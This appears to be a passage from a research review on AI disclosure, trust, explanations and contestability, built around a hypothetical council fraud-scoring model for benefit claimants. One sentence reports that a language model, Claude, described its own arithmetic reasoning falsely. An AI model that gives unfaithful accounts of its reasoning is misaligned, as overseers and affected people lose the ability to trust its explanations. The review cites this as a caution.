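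No one measured demand for mechanistic explanation. In their first four studies, Nussberger and colleagues defined an explainable AI as one whose decisions someone could explain "in non-technical terms". For the slider, they defined explainability as the possibility of understanding how an AI arrives at its decision, and reminded participants that this depended on understanding the criteria it used. Participants who moved the slider towards accuracy were therefore giving up their own understanding of those criteria, and may not have been expressing any view about whether specialists should study the network. The closest tests of expert examination were the independent scrutiny in the German experiments and the bias audit in the hiring experiment. People gave both some weight, but neither involved explaining a model's internal computation.

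Mechanistic interpretability lets researchers study a trained network without changing the version that the public uses. The work is expensive, but it doesn't require the council to accept a model that delays rent for a larger number of honest people.

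## How disclosing AI use affects trust and acceptance

Most American adults in Pew's survey wanted healthcare providers to tell them about any use of AI, and people who follow the news want much the same from journalists. The Press Council of South Africa's *Readers say they want journalists to disclose AI use* describes a 2024 survey by American newsrooms and Trusting News, a nonprofit that trains journalists. Of more than 6,000 responses, 93.8% favoured disclosure.

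Ten newsrooms wrote careful notices about AI use and attached them to real stories. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust* reports that 42% of the readers who gave feedback said the notice made them less likely to trust the story, while 30% said it made them more likely to. These readers chose to respond, so they probably felt more strongly than most. Lynn Walsh, the associate director of Trusting News, said she was disappointed, according to a report by WVXU (2026).

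If a council discloses that it uses an AI model to detect fraud, claimants may trust it less than they did before, and less than a neighbouring council that uses the same model without disclosing it.

### Trust in whoever discloses

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, on how people judge someone who admits to using AI at work. In every experiment, participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't.

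*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three examples of disclosure reducing trust. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

Schilke and Reimann tested several ways to reduce the loss of trust that follows when people disclose using AI. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed its output, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell less among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but about as much among frequent users of AI as among everyone else. Trust fell most when a third party exposed the AI use, for instance with an AI detector.

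According to a passage Glessmer (2025) quotes from the paper, people trust someone who discloses using AI even less than an AI system that does the same task alone, so a general dislike of algorithms doesn't fully explain the penalty. Schilke and Reimann propose that disclosure reduces perceived legitimacy, by which they mean the belief that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. People expect a professor to use her own judgement when grading, and when she discloses using AI, they learn that she may not have. This kind of legitimacy concerns how someone does a job, so it is narrower than a belief about whether a council has the right to run a scoring scheme.

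Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examined this explanation more closely. They asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had told them she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. When asked whether her disclosure was socially inappropriate, 76 had concerns. They complained that the practice was unusual and insincere, and that she was avoiding her own work. In the answers quoted in the paper, however, respondents objected to her using ChatGPT rather than to her disclosing it.

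In a follow-up experiment, 94 people played warehouse workers who read a letter dismissing a colleague. Those who learned that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less, by a little under half a standard deviation. They also rated him as less committed and less authentic, and his way of working as less typical. These ratings statistically accounted for the loss of trust, but the researchers measured them without varying them separately, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain. Participants were judging a stranger, and people might be more forgiving of a manager they had known for years.

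### Trust in the item, and belief in what it says

A reader can think less of a newspaper for using AI and still believe the article. Experiments on AI labels therefore need to measure trust in the content separately from trust in its source.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a label on a random sample of 3,861 British adults, whereas most such experiments use volunteers from online panels. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page designed to look like BBC News. Half got a version labeled at the end as generated by ChatGPT. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general worry about misinformation.

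*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for persuasion. A label can evidently make readers doubt a text a little without making it less persuasive, so labels may not protect voters well from propaganda.

The label had less effect on participants in the British experiment who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The results imply that it lowered perceived accuracy by about a quarter of a point without the explanation and by less than a tenth of a point with it. The survey took place in mid-2024, when many people had heard little about the technology, so the effect may have shrunk since. But Schilke and Reimann found that familiarity with AI made no difference to how much people trusted someone who disclosed using it, and in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust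 you less* (2025) they leave open whether this loss of trust will fade.

AI labels also reduce belief in true information. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* describes two experiments at the University of Zurich with nearly 2,000 people. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less credible whether they were true or false, and even when a human had written them. Participants assumed that AI had written the entire article. In a 2026 experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that a label lowered the credibility of correct science information, and that the label's effect depended on whether the information was true.

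Disclosing AI use can lower trust in a text's source even when people's view of the text itself doesn't change. Toff and Simon found that readers trusted news less when it was labelled as AI-generated, although they didn't rate it as less accurate or less fair. Listing the sources used for an article largely prevented this loss of trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which an AI label didn't change readers' trust in the quality of a text, but they thought its creator was less qualified and had made less effort.

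Labels can also change how people judge unlabeled items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the "implied truth effect", which researchers found with credibility warnings. When only some items have a warning, people believe the others more, even after the researchers explain how they decided which items to label. If AI labels work in the same way, readers will place extra trust in publishers who use AI without disclosing it.

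### Bare notices and fuller ones

In the 2024 survey, 94.2% of readers considered it important that a notice explain how journalists would keep the work ethical and accurate. Slightly fewer, 91.5%, considered it important to know whether a human had reviewed the work, and 87.2% considered it important to know why the journalists had used AI. Respondents could rate every item as important without having to choose among them.

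Trusting News and Benjamin Toff, a journalism researcher, tested some of these details on 3,995 Americans. Participants read a story from an invented news organisation. Some saw no notice about AI, and some saw a notice that no AI was used. The rest were told that AI was used. Some of their notices said only that, others also explained how, others added that there was human review, and the fullest also gave the reason for using AI. Confidence in the organisation rose with each added detail, but it stayed below the level among people who saw no notice or were told that no AI was used.

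The loss of trust came mainly from readers who knew most about how journalism works. Among all readers, they had the most confidence in the organisation when it gave no notice of AI use and the least when it gave one. A more detailed notice softened their reaction. Readers who knew less about journalism showed no significant change. Knowledgeable readers may better understand what can go wrong when a machine analyses documents, or they may just value traditional reporting more.

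Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found a different result in answers from 34 people in the Netherlands. Participants first read articles without a notice, then articles with either a one-line notice or a detailed one, which described the steps that involved AI, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors. They could spend a token to see an article's source, and they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

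| | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Only the detailed notice reduced trust, and only for lifestyle articles. Its effect on subscriptions was statistically significant only when AI had written most of the text. Yet 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed notice when they saw both notices.

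The notices' wording may explain why detail helped in one study and hurt in the other. For lightly edited articles, the one-line notice said that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process". The detailed version listed help with structure, language and fact-checking, so its readers learned of more AI use as well as more safeguards. The fixed order may also have affected the results, since readers could have been tired or bored by the time they saw any notice.

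Most people who preferred a one-line notice wanted the option to click for more, much as the British participants who designed a public-sector notice wanted two tiers. But readers can easily miss a notice they have to open. When Trusting News tried notices that appeared only when a reader moved the cursor over a label, 44% of readers noticed them, compared with more than 80% for notices at the side or bottom of the page.

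None of these notices explained what data the AI system used, which may matter little for a translated article but would matter a good deal to the housing-benefit claimant. The experiments come closest to testing the council's notice when their notices also state the AI's purpose and mention human review, but their readers only have to decide whether to believe a story, while the claimant has to deal with an office that can delay her rent.

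### Descriptions of AI in government

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied reactions to public authorities. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in Britain, each of whom read one description of tax administration, one of welfare benefits and one of bail decisions. In some descriptions, officials did all the work. In others, AI took over routine tasks and brought clear benefits. The remaining descriptions mentioned the same benefits but added one structural risk:

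- the government could come to depend on AI and lose the human expertise to do without it;
- people might not be able to challenge decisions fully;
- nobody might be able to see how the system reached them.

When respondents read only about the benefits of AI, their average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also felt they had less control over government decisions. When the description added any of the risks, trust fell below the level for human officials. Respondents' average sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less AI.

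The added paragraphs described a worse system as well as a more honest government, so these results don't isolate the effect of candour. A benefits system deserves less trust if people can't fully challenge its decisions. The experiment does show that a council that cares only about being trusted should publish a notice that lists the system's benefits and leaves out the line about claimants whose earnings vary.

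### Backfiring, or working as it should

The lower trust among people told about AI use can be read as people using a fact that the organisation owed them. Participants who saw no notice presumably assumed that a person had done the work, so their trust was higher partly because they were mistaken, and it is odd to count the loss of a mistaken belief as damage. The findings can also be read as showing that disclosure backfires, because people trust an organisation less for trying to show that it is honest, and some of them stop believing accurate information.

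The second reading fits much of the evidence on trust in people. Someone who lets ChatGPT draft a dismissal letter may really have put less effort into it, so readers who judge him less committed could be right. This reading also explains how people can demand disclosure and then punish it, just as someone may want every restaurant to display its hygiene rating and still avoid the ones with low ratings. An earlier experiment found that notice made government use of algorithms more acceptable, but its participants were judging whether a system should come with notice, while participants in the trust experiments were reacting to learning that AI had been used. People may well think that an authority that gives notice is behaving more legitimately, and still think less of its use of AI after reading the notice.

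Some results support the first reading, though. *The transparency dilemma* reports that disclosure lowered trust even when people already knew AI was involved, so the penalty can't come only from learning that AI was used. The Zurich participants doubted true headlines that people had written. In EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, Schilke and Reimann observe that people criticise others for using AI while using it themselves.

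Average trust can't settle the argument, because it doesn't show whether people trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones. Suppose two councils use fraud models, one reliable and one not, and claimants rate their trust in each out of 10. The average across both models could be the same whichever one claimants trusted more.

| | Reliable model | Unreliable model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
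| Before any notice | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| After a notice that gives error rates | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| After a bare notice that AI is in use | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both notices reduce average trust by two points, but the first helps claimants tell the good model from the bad one, while the second only makes them more suspicious of both. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) calls trust "calibrated" when it matches what AI can reliably do. Calibration is a much better test of a notice than the amount of trust it produces.

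To apply the test, researchers have to show people both reliable and unreliable material. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) criticises an earlier study of labels on images because every image in it was both AI-made and misleading. Labels reduced belief in those images, but the study couldn't show how they would affect belief in harmless images. Experiments that included true material suggest that bare labels perform badly. A plausible reason, given in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence*, is that a label categorises an item without providing any evidence about the item itself.

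The case against bare labels on content is therefore fairly strong. It doesn't extend to a notice like the council's, which tells claimants about the model's errors, because none of these researchers tested whether such a notice helps people tell good systems from bad ones. Toff and Simon's result is encouraging because the list of sources that restored readers' trust also gave them something to check.

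Readers in the Dutch study also checked sources more often when a notice was present. Advocates of accountability should welcome this, though a newspaper might regret it. The reason readers gave most often was curiosity about the topic, so the notice may explain only part of the increase. For the council, the equivalent would be more claimants asking whether the model had their details right, which staff might record as a fall in satisfaction.

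### Why silence can pay

An organisation that discloses its use of AI loses some trust for certain, while one that stays silent loses more trust but only if someone exposes it. Let *d* be the loss from disclosing, *x* the larger loss from exposure and *p* the chance of exposure. An organisation that cares only about trust will stay silent if:

> p × x < d

If disclosing AI use lowers trust by 20 points and being exposed lowers it by 30, staying silent loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. Schilke and Reimann showed that exposure lowers trust more than disclosure does, but this does little to deter people from staying silent when exposure is unlikely. A teacher can at least run an essay through an AI detector, though detectors are unreliable. A claimant who receives a letter asking for payslips cannot tell from it that a model selected her.

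The implied truth effect would give organisations even more reason not to disclose, since those that said nothing would gain credibility whenever others disclosed. Schilke and Reimann warn that compulsory disclosure without strong enforcement puts an unfair burden on those who comply. A council that voluntarily publishes a record under the British standard carries the same burden, since it accepts a loss of trust that its neighbours can avoid.

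The same incentive encourages vague notices. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), researchers discussed disclosing AI use in their own papers. They often saw disclosure as an "honour" system because nobody verifies it. One preferred to "keep it high level", and another would mention AI only if its role was substantial, because they worried about how readers would react. A cautious council might likewise write that it uses "modern digital tools" to process claims.

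In *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)*, Trusting News still tells journalists to disclose, arguing that audiences keep asking for it, that journalism's ethics codes support it and that hiding AI use could do more damage. The formula shows why the last argument is the weakest. The other two hold even if nobody would ever find out about the AI use.

Schilke and Reimann suggest pairing compulsory disclosure with a campaign that presents AI use as normal. This should reduce the trust organisations lose by disclosing, but it would help careless organisations as well as careful ones, so people might become more trusting but worse at judging which organisations deserve it. Enforcement would do more for a claimant whose council uses a scoring model, because an inspector can find the model in the council's purchasing records even if the council has never mentioned it.

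## Whether explanations help lay people judge and contest decisions

The council's letter about her varying income and recent move may seem clear to the claimant and improve her opinion of the council. But she may still be unable to predict what the model will do next year, notice that it used a wrong date, or win an appeal. Researchers have tested abilities like these, and an explanation that improves one often does nothing for the others.

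In most of the experiments, participants act like the council's officer rather than the claimant. They see a model's advice, sometimes with an explanation, and make the decision themselves. The results matter to the claimant because an officer who can't spot the model's mistakes won't protect her from them. But the experiments are weaker evidence about what she could do with a letter explaining the decision to her.

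### Trust and satisfaction

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports an early experiment with 103 people on an online course, using grades that mattered to them. Other students had graded their essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh and lenient markers. Some participants saw only their final grade, some also read a short account of the adjustment, and some saw that account along with each marker's original grade and how the algorithm had changed it. They then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their markers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

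| What students saw | Trust when the grade was well below their own estimate | Trust when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and an account of the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and all the markers' grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students had more trust when they were given the account of the procedure, but not when they were also given the extra figures. Kizilcec suggests that the figures confused them or drew their attention back to the bad grade. Each version went to only 30 to 39 people, so the exact scores are uncertain. Lower trust isn't necessarily a bad result, because only the students who saw every marker's grade could tell whether one marker had been much harsher on them than the rest.

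The best evidence in favour of explaining public decisions comes from *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023). Participants considered either a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. The experiments separated *accessibility* (whether people can access the algorithm) from *explainability* (whether someone explains how it reached its result). Explanation raised perceived trustworthiness more than access did, and some of the benefit extended to the human official, though the effects differed between the two scenarios. *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China. Explanations again raised trust, but access mattered too, and the effects were larger where officials had more discretion.

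These results support sending the claimant a letter as well as publishing the model's code, but they concern only how trustworthy a decision seems. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, the second with 1,005 people. Explanations in any form increased trust, including trust shown in people's behaviour. The researchers suggest that citizens may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, a false letter could increase trust in the council as much as a true one.

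Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive link between explanation and trust, though most of the studies covered older kinds of AI rather than generative models. They also describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Residents valued the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool largely because researchers rather than a company had made it.

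People's satisfaction with an explanation is an equally poor guide to its usefulness. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants made decisions with help from a model that predicts how business processes will turn out. They found rule-based explanations the most satisfying and the easiest to understand. Counterfactual explanations improved their performance but satisfied them less. No style of explanation changed how confident they were in their decisions. A council that asked claimants which draft letter they preferred might therefore choose a less helpful one.

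### Predicting what the model will do

When asked, many people will say they understand a model even if they don't. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a stricter test that required people to guess the model's output before seeing it.

Their four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, used a model that estimates the prices of New York apartments. Some participants saw the model's whole formula, including how much each input added to the price. Others saw a black box that gave only the price. The model used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. The researchers chose apartments for which all the versions gave almost identical prices, so that any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

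People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what price the model would predict, while those who saw the eight-input formula were worst, worse even than those who saw no formula. The claimant could probably learn to predict a score based on address changes and late documents. But if the council sent her every weight in its neural network, she might understand the model less well than if it had sent her nothing.

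### Noticing the model's mistakes

The same researchers then tested whether people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who saw the formula had the information to work this out, yet they corrected the price less than people who saw only the black box. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, which used prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

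Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who were then shown the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than people shown the formula in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

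The council could apply both findings. Its officers could read a claimant's papers and form a view before seeing the model's reasons, and the software could warn them about claims unlike those in the training data. The findings apply less well to the claimant, who has private knowledge of her case that participants pricing apartments lack. They can easily overlook a third bathroom, but she is unlikely to overlook a letter saying that she moved three times when she moved twice. These experiments may therefore underestimate how well affected people can spot factual errors about themselves.

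Explanations can help only people who read them, and many participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) spent little time on the ones they received. An officer with a long queue of claims may spend even less time.

People may do better when an explanation directs them to a particular kind of fault. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people without expertise read profiles of convicted criminals and decided whether to grant parole, both with and without help from AI. Explanations about fairness made their decisions fairer. This is encouraging for officers who want to avoid discriminating against shift workers, but someone must identify the unfairness before an explanation can point it out.

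### Knowing when to follow advice

An officer should follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far people moved towards a model's advice:

> weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If someone first estimates $1.0 million, sees the model's price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the visible two-input formula as to the eight-input black box. In the first experiment, people had reported slightly more confidence in the visible formula but followed it no more closely. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better on average if they had accepted the model's price unchanged.

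*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in earlier studies reporting that explanations improved decisions, the model alone did better than the person and model together. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. When the model is so much more accurate than the person, even a bad explanation will look helpful if it makes the person defer to the model.

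Bansal and colleagues ran a fairer test, with 1,626 people and tasks at which the model was about as good as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school entrance exam. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words 88%. On none of the tasks did adding an explanation significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone.

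The averages conceal two effects that roughly cancelled out. For beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. (On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the model was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easier to see.)

A made-up example shows why this matters to the claimant. Suppose the model advises officers on 100 claims and is right about 80. Without explanations, officers accept 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, those rates rise to 95% and 70%.

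| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82 |

The council would report the same accuracy in both cases. But if the model has wrongly flagged the claimant, the chance that an officer will correct the mistake has fallen from 50% to 30%.

Participants also overestimated how much explanations helped them. On the exam questions, some participants saw explanations that added an argument for a second answer whenever the model was unsure, and 63% of them agreed that the AI's assistance was useful. Only 45% agreed among those who saw just the model's answer and confidence, but the two groups' scores didn't differ significantly.

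*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. Advice with an explanation improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations over no advice, but by only 0.09 over the same kind of advice without an explanation, so most of the benefit came from the advice itself. Scores on Bansal's beer task had a standard deviation of about five percentage points among people who had the model's help, so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations there would be less than half a point.

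Even 0.09 may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in studies with a low risk, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Feature attribution did slightly better (0.11) than examples of similar cases (0.07) or counterfactuals (−0.02), but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag measured only accuracy, and left out studies in which people got explanations after a task to help them learn for the next one. People in those studies were in much the same position as a claimant who reads this year's letter to prepare for next year.

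#### Explanations in conversation

A chatbot can let a claimant ask why her address affected a decision, which a bar chart can't do. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that explains a model's advice in conversation. People who had explanations relied on the model too much, partly because they understood it better and trusted it more. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to give up a wrong answer when its advice was right, but also more likely to give up a right answer when its advice was wrong.

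In the same experiment, people who scored higher on a test of which inputs mattered also made better decisions. This correlation may not be causal, since careful people may do well at both. It still suggests that designers should check what users have learned as well as ask whether the conversation helped.

There is much less evidence about explanations that language models write than about highlighted words and bar charts. For the exam questions in Bansal's study, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones, and arguments for the model's wrong answers made participants do worse. A language model can produce arguments like these for any answer. It may also describe its own reasoning falsely, as Claude did when explaining its arithmetic, and answer follow-up questions just as fluently.

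#### Telling people where the model is weak

The council's notice warned that its model makes more mistakes with people whose earnings vary. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested whether this kind of information improves decisions. They asked 272 Americans to judge whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from a model that judged 80% of the cases correctly.

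The researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict when the first model would be wrong. The second model sorted people into groups, and some participants saw how often the first model had been right about people in the same group.

| What participants saw | Average correct, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| No AI | 31.2 |
| The model's answer | 31.6 |
| Its answer, and a statement that it is right 80% of the time | 31.8 |
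| Its answer, and its confidence in that answer | 33.0 |
| Its answer, its overall accuracy, and its accuracy for similar people | 32.6 |

Only the participants in the last two rows did significantly better than people without AI. A general accuracy figure helped very little, because it doesn't show which answers to doubt. This suggests officers would benefit more from a warning on the claimant's own file than from a line in a public notice.

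But people followed the figures even when they were misleading. The researchers gave half of the model's wrong answers a high confidence or accuracy figure, and people accepted those answers more often than when they saw no figure. When the figure was suitably low, they accepted wrong answers less often than with no figure. Behzad and colleagues conclude that accuracy for similar people is slightly better than confidence at helping users judge when to trust the model, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

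Participants who saw these figures made better decisions than the others but did not report understanding the model any better. The reverse happened with the exam questions.

### Getting a decision changed

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish *recourse*, where a claimant uses an explanation to get a better decision next time, from *contesting*, where she uses it to have a past decision revoked. To contest a decision, she needs enough information to support a demand that it be revoked. Advice to send her documents on time helps with recourse, but it gives her no reason to think that the council made a mistake.

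Huang and Grote argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. Suppose the council's file records three moves because a clerk entered one of them twice. The council tells her in its letter that she would have avoided the check if she had sent every document on time. This is true given the data on file, but it doesn't help her discover the duplicate entry.

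One proposal would let people put a limited number of their own counterfactuals to the model. Under the formula that counts address changes and late documents, the claimant could enter her real history of two moves and one late document. The model would return 0.52, below the threshold of 0.70. Since the council had given her 0.71, she would know that something on her file was wrong. The proposal is promising but untested, and she would find the duplicate faster if the council showed her the file.

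Access to records may matter more than the quality of the explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examined 121 resolved cases and recorded how well the organisation had explained its decision, whether the affected person had access to evidence to check it, and whether the challenge succeeded.

| Quality of explanation | Succeeded with access to evidence | Succeeded without access |
|---|---|---|
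| High | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

People with access to evidence succeeded in challenging decisions about equally often whether they had a detailed explanation or none. Even detailed explanations of the factors didn't help people without access, but there were only 13 such cases. Access wasn't assigned at random, so the people who got it may also have had better lawyers or stronger cases. The high success rate suggests that these weren't ordinary appeals. We also can't tell from these cases how many people never challenged a decision because nobody had given them a reason to suspect it.

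Many people who disagree with a decision don't appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Myers West of users whose posts online platforms had removed. Of these users, 230 had appealed and had difficulty with the process, while 245 had not appealed. Some of the 245 didn't know how, and others didn't expect a reply. A better explanation of the removal wouldn't have solved either problem. A council's letter to a claimant should therefore say where to send an appeal and when to expect an answer.

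*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that organisations could choose what to explain, and how, so that fewer people contest decisions. It adds that a counterfactual explanation is unlikely to provide enough information for a challenge in court. A letter that mentions only the late document might both discourage an appeal and leave out information needed for a court challenge.

If the claimant objects to the rule itself, she needs different information. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that people who contest a decision also need to know why an organisation developed and deployed the system. Yurrita calls these *process-centric explanations*, and they overlap with the public reasons that Pamuk wants officials to give. Yurrita also criticises most studies for measuring how explanations affect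 people's sense of fairness without considering their right to contest decisions.

People in the claimant's position may doubt that an appeal would work. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right to appeal welfare decisions made with AI raised benefit recipients' trust only slightly and didn't change their basic rejection of such systems. People not on benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. A council that tested its letter on the general public could also overestimate claimants' trust.

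### Which explanation for which task

The evidence favours fitting the information to each person's task over giving everyone the same explanation. People who want to predict what a model will do are better served by a short rule with few inputs than by full detail. Officers deciding whether to follow advice need an indication of its reliability in the case before them, which Behzad's results suggest helps more than the model's overall accuracy. They should also form their own view first. For claimants who suspect an error, the best-supported option is access to the data and records behind the decision, though this support comes from observed cases rather than an experiment.

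The benefit of counterfactuals is less certain. They improved performance in the study of business processes but made no difference on average in Haag's analysis. Neither tested whether counterfactuals help someone get a better decision next time, which is their main purpose. A convincing test would follow real claimants for a year and compare those who got a counterfactual with those who got a plain list of their data.

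None of the experiments described here gave lay people an explanation based on mechanistic interpretability. Haag's analysis covered feature attribution, counterfactuals and examples, and Dhar and colleagues describe mechanistic research as still largely aimed at developers. The nearest equivalent is the apartment formula, which completely and accurately described how a very simple model worked. Seeing it helped people predict the model's output when the model had two inputs, but made them worse at correcting its mistakes. This is a reason not to send claimants a diagram of the council's network, but it is weak evidence about whether a short summary of what engineers found inside the network would help them.

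Researchers could test such a summary by giving officers a model with a known fault and telling half of them, in plain words, how shift workers' scores changed when engineers switched off the income units. They would then count how many wrongly flagged claims each group caught.

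## How published information and expert access have worked in practice

The claimant is unlikely to look up her council in a public register, and even less likely to read an engineer's account of its network. Few end-users know what a system card is, and the people who helped to design the British recording standard expected journalists and researchers to go through the details on the public's behalf. Advocates of use disclosure and of mechanistic explanation therefore depend on the same kinds of reader, such as reporters, courts and specialist evaluators. The record of what these readers have done goes back only a few years, but it includes cases involving several welfare-fraud systems much like the council's.

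### Registers of public algorithms

The British government published the first version of its recording standard in November 2021 and piloted it in the first half of 2022. The OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation (OPSI) says the first six reports covered central administrations, police forces and regulators. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but departments were slow to comply. *Revealed: bias found in AI system used to detect UK benefits fraud*, a December 2024 Guardian article by Robert Booth, reported that an independent count had found at least 55 automated tools in use by public authorities, while the official register listed nine. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, reported that there were 33 records in January 2025.

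The government then promised a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March 2025. It met that target by the end of the year, and the register grew to 125 records. This is a big improvement, but the target covered only departments, not their associated public bodies. It also relied on departments to list their own tools, so a tool that nobody identified wouldn't count as missing. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* notes that the policy also includes steps to protect sensitive information, which departments are most likely to invoke for fraud detection.

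Booth's article was mainly about a fraud model that the Department for Work and Pensions uses to pick out suspicious requests for advances of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had used freedom of information law to get the department's internal fairness analysis. The analysis showed significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and the department hadn't yet tested for bias by race or sex. The department replied that a person always makes the final decision.

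An internal document containing test results exposed the disparities. A register entry that gave only the model's purpose and data would not have revealed them. But the charity could ask for the analysis only because the department had disclosed the model's existence in its annual accounts. The best defence of a register with brief entries is that investigators can still learn from them what to request.

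In Australia, most federal agencies have had to publish a statement on their use of AI since February 2025. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many departments' statements were hard to find or contained little useful information. Outsiders have still found a use for them. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that saves each version of the statements and compares the wording, so readers can see when an agency has quietly dropped a promise. The software can miss changes when an agency redesigns its website, but a journalist could hardly track every agency's statement by hand.

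Amsterdam opened one of the first city registers in 2020, and the Dutch government followed with a national one in 2022. Researchers have paid more attention to what such registers contain than to who reads them. GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) catalogues the information that registers publish about each stage of a system's life. Universities and civil society groups run some of the registers it surveys, and these can list tools that a government would rather leave out. A companion report by Arriagada and Garrido (2024) adds case studies from Chile, the EU and Britain. In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Cath and Jansen argue more fundamentally that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers are built on the assumption that a city should be using the systems they list.

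A register can work even if only a few determined people read it, so visitor numbers are a poor measure of its success. A better measure would be the number of requests, complaints or audits prompted by its entries, but nobody seems to have counted these.

### What AI companies publish

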